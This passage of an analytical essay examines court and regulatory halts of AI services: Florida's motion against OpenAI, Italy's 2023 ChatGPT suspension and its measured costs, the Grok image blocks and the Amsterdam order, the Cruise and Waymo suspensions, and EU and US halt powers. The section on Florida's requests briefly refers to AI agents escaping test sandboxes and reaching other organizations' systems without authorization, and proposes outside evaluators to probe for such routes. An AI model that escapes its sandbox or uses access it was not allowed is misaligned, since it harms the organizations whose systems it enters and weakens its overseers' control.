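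Altman's statements help Florida because an executive who has publicly warned about the dangers of his technology cannot easily call those dangers imaginary. The statements are much weaker as evidence that OpenAI consents to this particular order, since a company can want rules that bind the whole industry and still oppose one that binds only itself. If OpenAI stopped while its competitors continued, the public might gain little safety. The same concern was part of the reason the New Mexico judge refused to restrict infinite scroll on Meta's platforms.

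### How OpenAI might answer

OpenAI did not immediately comment on the motion. In October 2025 it opposed a similar request from a man who asked a federal judge to bar it from operating in Hawaii. OpenAI argued that his fears about AI's future effects were not an injury and that keeping the company out of Hawaii would not cure them, according to Mealey's report *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Uthmeier is in a stronger position because a statute authorizes him to sue for the public and he can point to particular deaths and incidents. But the second argument still applies to him, since an order about OpenAI's research would not stop Floridians from using other companies' agents.

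OpenAI has argued in the Florida State University case that it could not foresee a user's crime, and it has argued in Doe's case that a broad order would violate its users' free speech. Both arguments would be useful against a ban on minors.

### Which terms a court could supervise

Florida's test for a temporary injunction resembles the federal one in *Winter*, but courts also consider whether damages would be inadequate. Florida courts have often presumed irreparable harm when the government enforces a statute that protects the public. This presumption helps most with the requests based on consumer-protection law. Florida's rules, like the federal ones, require an injunction to be specific.

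| Request | Fit with the June complaint | Whether a court could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent guardrails | Weak | Not as worded |
| No minors on ChatGPT in Florida | Fair | Partly; it depends on age checks |
| No data from children under 13 without consent | Close | Yes, for users whose age OpenAI knows |
| No false claims about safety or accuracy | Close | Yes, if the order lists the claims |
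| No human-like manner | Fair | First-person words, yes; manner, no |
| No prolonging of conversations | Fair | Only with a defined test |

The request about children's data is the strongest. The complaint already lists five conditions, including written notice to parents and a way for them to review what OpenAI has collected. A judge could copy these into an order, and an inspector could check each one. The order would be difficult to apply, though, because Florida itself says ChatGPT begins collecting data from people who have not created an account, when OpenAI has no date of birth for them.

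A court could also easily supervise an order against false claims if the order identified the claims. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and a judge who found that statement misleading could forbid it. But like New Mexico's penalty for deception, such an order would let OpenAI comply by deleting the statement without changing the model.

Barring minors would do more to change what happens to them, and Character Technologies has shown that a chatbot company can stay in business after doing so. But ChatGPT has far more ordinary uses for a teenager than a companion app does, such as help with algebra, so teenagers would lose more by being barred from it. A judge could order something narrower, such as making the parental controls compulsory for every user whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. An auditor could check compliance with either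 order by opening 500 accounts that behave like a 14-year-old's and counting how many get full access.

A program can check the ban on first-person language by counting how often ChatGPT writes "I", but the ban is easy to evade. A chatbot that wrote "your friend here understands your pain" would pass and could be just as harmful as before. The request about prolonging conversations is vaguer but targets the harm more directly. The judge could make it testable by having an auditor end 1,000 conversations with a goodbye and count how often ChatGPT asks another question or urges the user to stay.

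The halt on development has the most serious problems. "Independent" could mean a government laboratory, a consultant that OpenAI pays or a separate team within the company. "New model" might cover every retrained version, in which case the order would delay even a version retrained to respond better to suicidal users. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so a judge in Highlands County could face a new dispute about the order every month. The complaint also asked the court to stop harmful practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI builds its models elsewhere for customers around the world.

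A narrower version would suit the agent incidents better:

> Before the defendant tests an agent that can run programs, a court-approved outside evaluator shall try to reach the internet from the test system by any route the defendant has not authorized. The defendant shall not begin the test until the evaluator has tried and failed. The defendant shall report any unauthorized access to another organization's systems to that organization and to the court within 72 hours.

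A judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed this order without ruling on how capable a model may become. The order would not prevent every incident, because an agent may find a route the evaluator missed.

Even a small chance that a court halts new models gives OpenAI a financial reason to invest in outside safeguards. An award at New Mexico's rate of about $450 per resident would cost the company roughly $10 billion in Florida, or 1.2 percent of its valuation. If a lasting halt would reduce that valuation by a third, or about $280 billion, a 4 percent chance of one would be an expected loss of about $11 billion, slightly more than the award. OpenAI could reduce that chance by hiring credible independent evaluators before the judge rules.

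The size of that loss is also a reason for the judge to be cautious. Someone who wins a temporary injunction usually has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, but Florida's rules let a judge excuse the state from posting one. If OpenAI stopped work for a year and then won at trial, it might recover nothing for the delay.

### Nine state courts

By early December, more than two months after Florida asked for emergency relief, the press had not reported a ruling on the motion. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, which have the same lawyers. Each state mainly accuses OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially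 to parents. Iowa also brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which gives it a more direct basis than Florida has for asking a judge to restrict that testing.

Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. If several courts awarded damages, the amounts would add up, but their injunctions could conflict. For example, a judge in Iowa might require age checks that a judge in Montana thought violated children's privacy. OpenAI could run different versions of ChatGPT in different states, as Meta must for accounts in New Mexico. But it can't easily train a model in nine different ways, so the states have a practical reason to agree on common terms before asking their judges to control how OpenAI develops its models.

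## Government halts of AI services and what they cost

Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models has almost no precedent in court, but governments and agencies have suspended several AI services since 2023. Those suspensions are the closest evidence of the benefits and harms such an order might bring.

An agency can usually act on its own initiative and hear most of the company's objections afterwards, while a judge has to wait for a plaintiff and weigh the evidence first. The agency can also lift the halt as soon as it is satisfied, so the company can negotiate with it directly. Some governments tell internet providers to block the service instead of giving the developer an order. A block works even if a foreign developer ignores it, but determined users can get around it.

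### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed payment details and conversations of 1.2 percent of ChatGPT's paying subscribers, according to iubenda, a company that sells privacy-compliance software. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an urgent investigation and on March 30 ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023) report that the Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to tell people how it used their data. The Garante also found no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train models. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

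OpenAI's leaders met the regulator on April 5, and the company offered changes in letters over the next two days, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The regulator then published its conditions for lifting the order in *ChatGPT* (2023). By April 30 OpenAI had to explain its use of data, give users and non-users a way to exercise their rights, and establish a legal basis for training on users' data.

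ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks. OpenAI had published a notice about the data it used for training and given people across Europe a way to object. It also asked Italian users to confirm their age, but it did not have to retrain the model.

*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* criticizes the ban as a flawed effort by officials who did not understand what makes generative AI different. The criticism has some merit, because a notice does little for someone whose data has already gone into a model. But the ban led OpenAI to make changes within four weeks that it had not made in the four months since ChatGPT's launch.

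### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

The suspension came suddenly and applied only to Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbors. An early version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian users who listed an employer or other organization became about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two business days of the suspension, then recovered. However, releases are rare, and the three other measures of activity showed no significant change.

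The economists have since replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured how users' activity changed from four workdays before the ban to four workdays after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries. They found no significant overall effect on output, though experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer of the problems reported in their software.

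Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in output is less certain than the increase in accepted changes. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, it was only weakly significant on one measure and not significant on the other two. One explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting beginners' time. The paper cites a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

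Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On Google's index of search interest, which runs from 0 to 100, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on the first workday than expected from the pattern in other EU countries, and 21 points higher on average over the week. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. GitHub's coding assistant remained available, so the study measures the loss of one tool that many people could replace or still reach.

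*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9 percent worse than shares in companies with less. Losing the use of ChatGPT can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a whole month. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules to come, or other news may have hurt the same companies that month.

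The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This comparison is more convincing because news about a company would reach both groups.

A halt of ChatGPT would cost far more today than in November 2023, when it had about 100 million weekly users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each user lost as much as in 2023, a worldwide halt would cost 12 times as much per day, or 24 times as much if each user also relied on the service twice as heavily. Current models also write much better code, so beginners would probably no longer benefit from losing them.

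Competing chatbots have improved too. If four in five users could immediately switch to an equally good one, the cost would fall from 24 times the 2023 level to about five times. Businesses that have built products on one company's model would need longer to switch, and if an order stopped every developer, users would have no alternative.

### Grok and the national blocks

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. People used it to alter pictures of strangers so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

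xAI had apparently invested little in preventing this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had also published three annual assessments of its risks, as EU law requires, without mentioning Grok.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed within a day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). Malaysia had already warned the company, but Grok's safeguards still depended largely on users reporting abuse, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16.

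The blocks were short. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, and Malaysia restored access within about two weeks, after X met the regulator and added safeguards, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia waited until February 1, when it restored access "conditionally" after accepting X's promise to obey its laws, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). During the blocks, people in the three countries who used Grok for homework or translation also lost access, although the complaint was about pictures.

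xAI restricted image generation to paying customers on January 9. On January 14 X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to paying customers too. Two days later, journalists at the Guardian could still use Grok to make videos of real women stripping to bikinis. The companies later told a Dutch court that stricter safeguards had been in place worldwide since at least January 20.

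A Philippine official said his government had checked xAI's safeguards and was "satisfied". Seven weeks later, a Dutch charity got Grok to undress a man in a video. A developer whose service is halted has a strong reason to pass whatever test will lift the halt, so a quick or shallow test can leave much of the problem unfixed.

### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a charity that works against online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were acting too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). Under Dutch law, a foundation can sue to protect a group of people without naming any of them. This avoids the obstacle in *Lyons*, because no individual had to prove that Grok would digitally undress her in the future.

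The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (March 26, 2026) barred xAI from generating sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands unless those people have explicitly consented, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok violates the order. xAI argued that users made the images and Grok was only their tool. The judge found it unnecessary to settle who was liable, because xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent the harm.

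The companies lost largely because of their own evidence. They insisted that Grok could not produce such images, but also told the court that nobody could guarantee perfect compliance. They had repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age because such prompts are forbidden. The video Offlimits had made three days before the hearing was enough to cast doubt on their safeguards.

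Like New Mexico's order on Meta's chatbots, the Dutch order on Grok does not specify an acceptable failure rate. It may also apply well beyond the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI must withdraw the function everywhere because Grok cannot determine where the person in a photograph lives.

Each of the three defendants, xAI and two X companies, faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeys, up to €10 million. The judge observed that they would pay nothing if Grok really could not make the images. But the cap makes the threat fairly weak. Each defendant would reach it after 100 days of disobedience, and the combined €30 million (about $35 million) is roughly 0.014 percent of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it bought the company in February 2026.

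Damages could be much larger. If a court awarded €1,000 for each of the 3 million images, xAI would owe €3 billion. Damages would match the cap even if only one image in 100 led to payment. But many of the images may show invented people, and many victims will never find out what strangers made from their photographs.

### How quickly each kind of pressure worked

| Pressure on xAI and X | When it began | Result |
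|---|---|---|
| Public outcry and official warnings | Around the new year | Restrictions on January 9 and 14 |
| National blocks | January 10 | Further safeguards; access restored between January 21 and February 1 |
| European Commission investigation | January 26 | No decision by December 3 |
| Dutch lawsuit | February 19 | Injunction on March 26 |
| Damages suits | During 2026 | No reported judgment by early December |

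Public outcry and the fear of official action probably prompted the first restriction, since it came a day before the first block. The blocks more plausibly led to the later safeguards, because X had to satisfy three governments to regain access to their countries. The Dutch court took five weeks, which is fast for a lawsuit, but xAI had already made its main changes by then, so the order's effect was to make the remaining failures expensive.

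The damages suits have been much slower. Women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations have brought a proposed class action in California, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to delay it or send it to Texas. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato sued xAI for damages in June. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a month later she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Compliance with that order would be easy to test with a few photographs of Asato, but the order would protect only her.

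Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies on November 23. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. xAI could not address that claim just by advertising less.

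### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the footage of the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise disputed this.

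Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. It changed the software so that a car would stay in place after such a collision, replaced much of its leadership and cut about a quarter of its staff. The suspension of its driverless permits had no end date, and Cruise never got them back. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

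Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, far less than General Motors lost. The suspension was not the only cause of that loss, since General Motors also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. But other companies could see that they might lose the whole business if they misled a regulator. Regulators give companies a reason to disclose accidents when they halt those that conceal one and treat those that report one promptly more leniently.

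Waymo, Cruise's main rival, faced a narrower halt. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Its passengers lost some time on longer trips but, unlike Cruise's, could still use the service.

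### When the replacement is more dangerous

In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At that rate, if California halted the whole service and every passenger switched to a car with a human driver, the halt would cause 100 injury crashes for every 18 it prevented.

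Some passengers would take a train or stay at home instead. Let *h* be the average harm per trip from the halted service, *s* the harm per trip from its replacement, and *r* the share of trips that move to the replacement. The halt increases total harm if

r × s > h.

With Waymo's figures, that happens once more than 18 percent of the trips move to human drivers, which seems very likely.

The calculation is less informative about the freeway ban. Waymo's figure is an average over all its driving, and its cars may do worse than human drivers around construction zones. A car that ignores a police roadblock could kill several workers at once, and because every car runs the same software, many could make the same mistake. But the ban also sends some trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians. A better-targeted order would bar the cars only from freeway construction zones until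 Waymo had fixed the problem.

Damages avoid much of this difficulty because Waymo can pay for the injuries it causes and keep operating. But they don't reward Waymo for the crashes it prevents. If Waymo had to pay for its 18 crashes while human drivers avoided paying for many of their 100, damages could also push passengers toward human drivers, the more dangerous option.

The same test gives a different result for Grok. Other programs can undress people in photographs, but Grok put the function inside a large social network and made it almost effortless to use. If only a tenth of its users moved to another program and did as much harm there, halting the function would reduce the harm by 90 percent. Users would also lose little, because the function has almost no legitimate use. Blocking all of Grok had the same benefit but deprived users of much more.

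Halting a general-purpose chatbot is harder to judge. Suppose it fails once in every 5,000 conversations with users at risk of suicide, and a downloadable model without safeguards fails once in every 500. A halt would increase the number of failures if more than one in ten of those conversations moved to the downloadable model. Before ordering a halt, a judge or regulator would need to find out where users are likely to go.

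### Who may order a halt

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and it can make the developer's own promises binding. The Commission does not need a court's approval first, but the developer can challenge its decision in court afterwards.

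A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, a far stronger threat than the Dutch penalty. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it would be a weak basis for an order against developing new models, like the one Florida wants.

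The power may also be slow in practice. The Commission has been investigating Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act, for more than ten months, while the American government presses it to enforce that law less strictly. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot act firmly over child sexual abuse material, where the law is clearest, it will struggle with more disputed harms. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026, but she doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

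The United States has no comparable federal power. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would create a limited version of this power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

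Safety advocates objected that the new bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. The new bill would not require model evaluators to be licensed, which could let a developer choose a lenient evaluator. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring a court's approval is useful because a judge can ask what users would lose and what they would use instead, and can stop an official from punishing a company for political reasons. The requirement that harm be "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the government could hardly call such an unlikely disaster imminent. The government would also need evidence, most of which is on the developer's own computers.

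None of the harms that led to the halts in Italy, Southeast Asia or California would meet the bill's standard. One compromise would let an agency suspend a model, or one of its functions, for two weeks but require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The agency could then act about as fast as the Garante did, and the developer would not have to wait years, or lose its business, before a court reviewed the decision.
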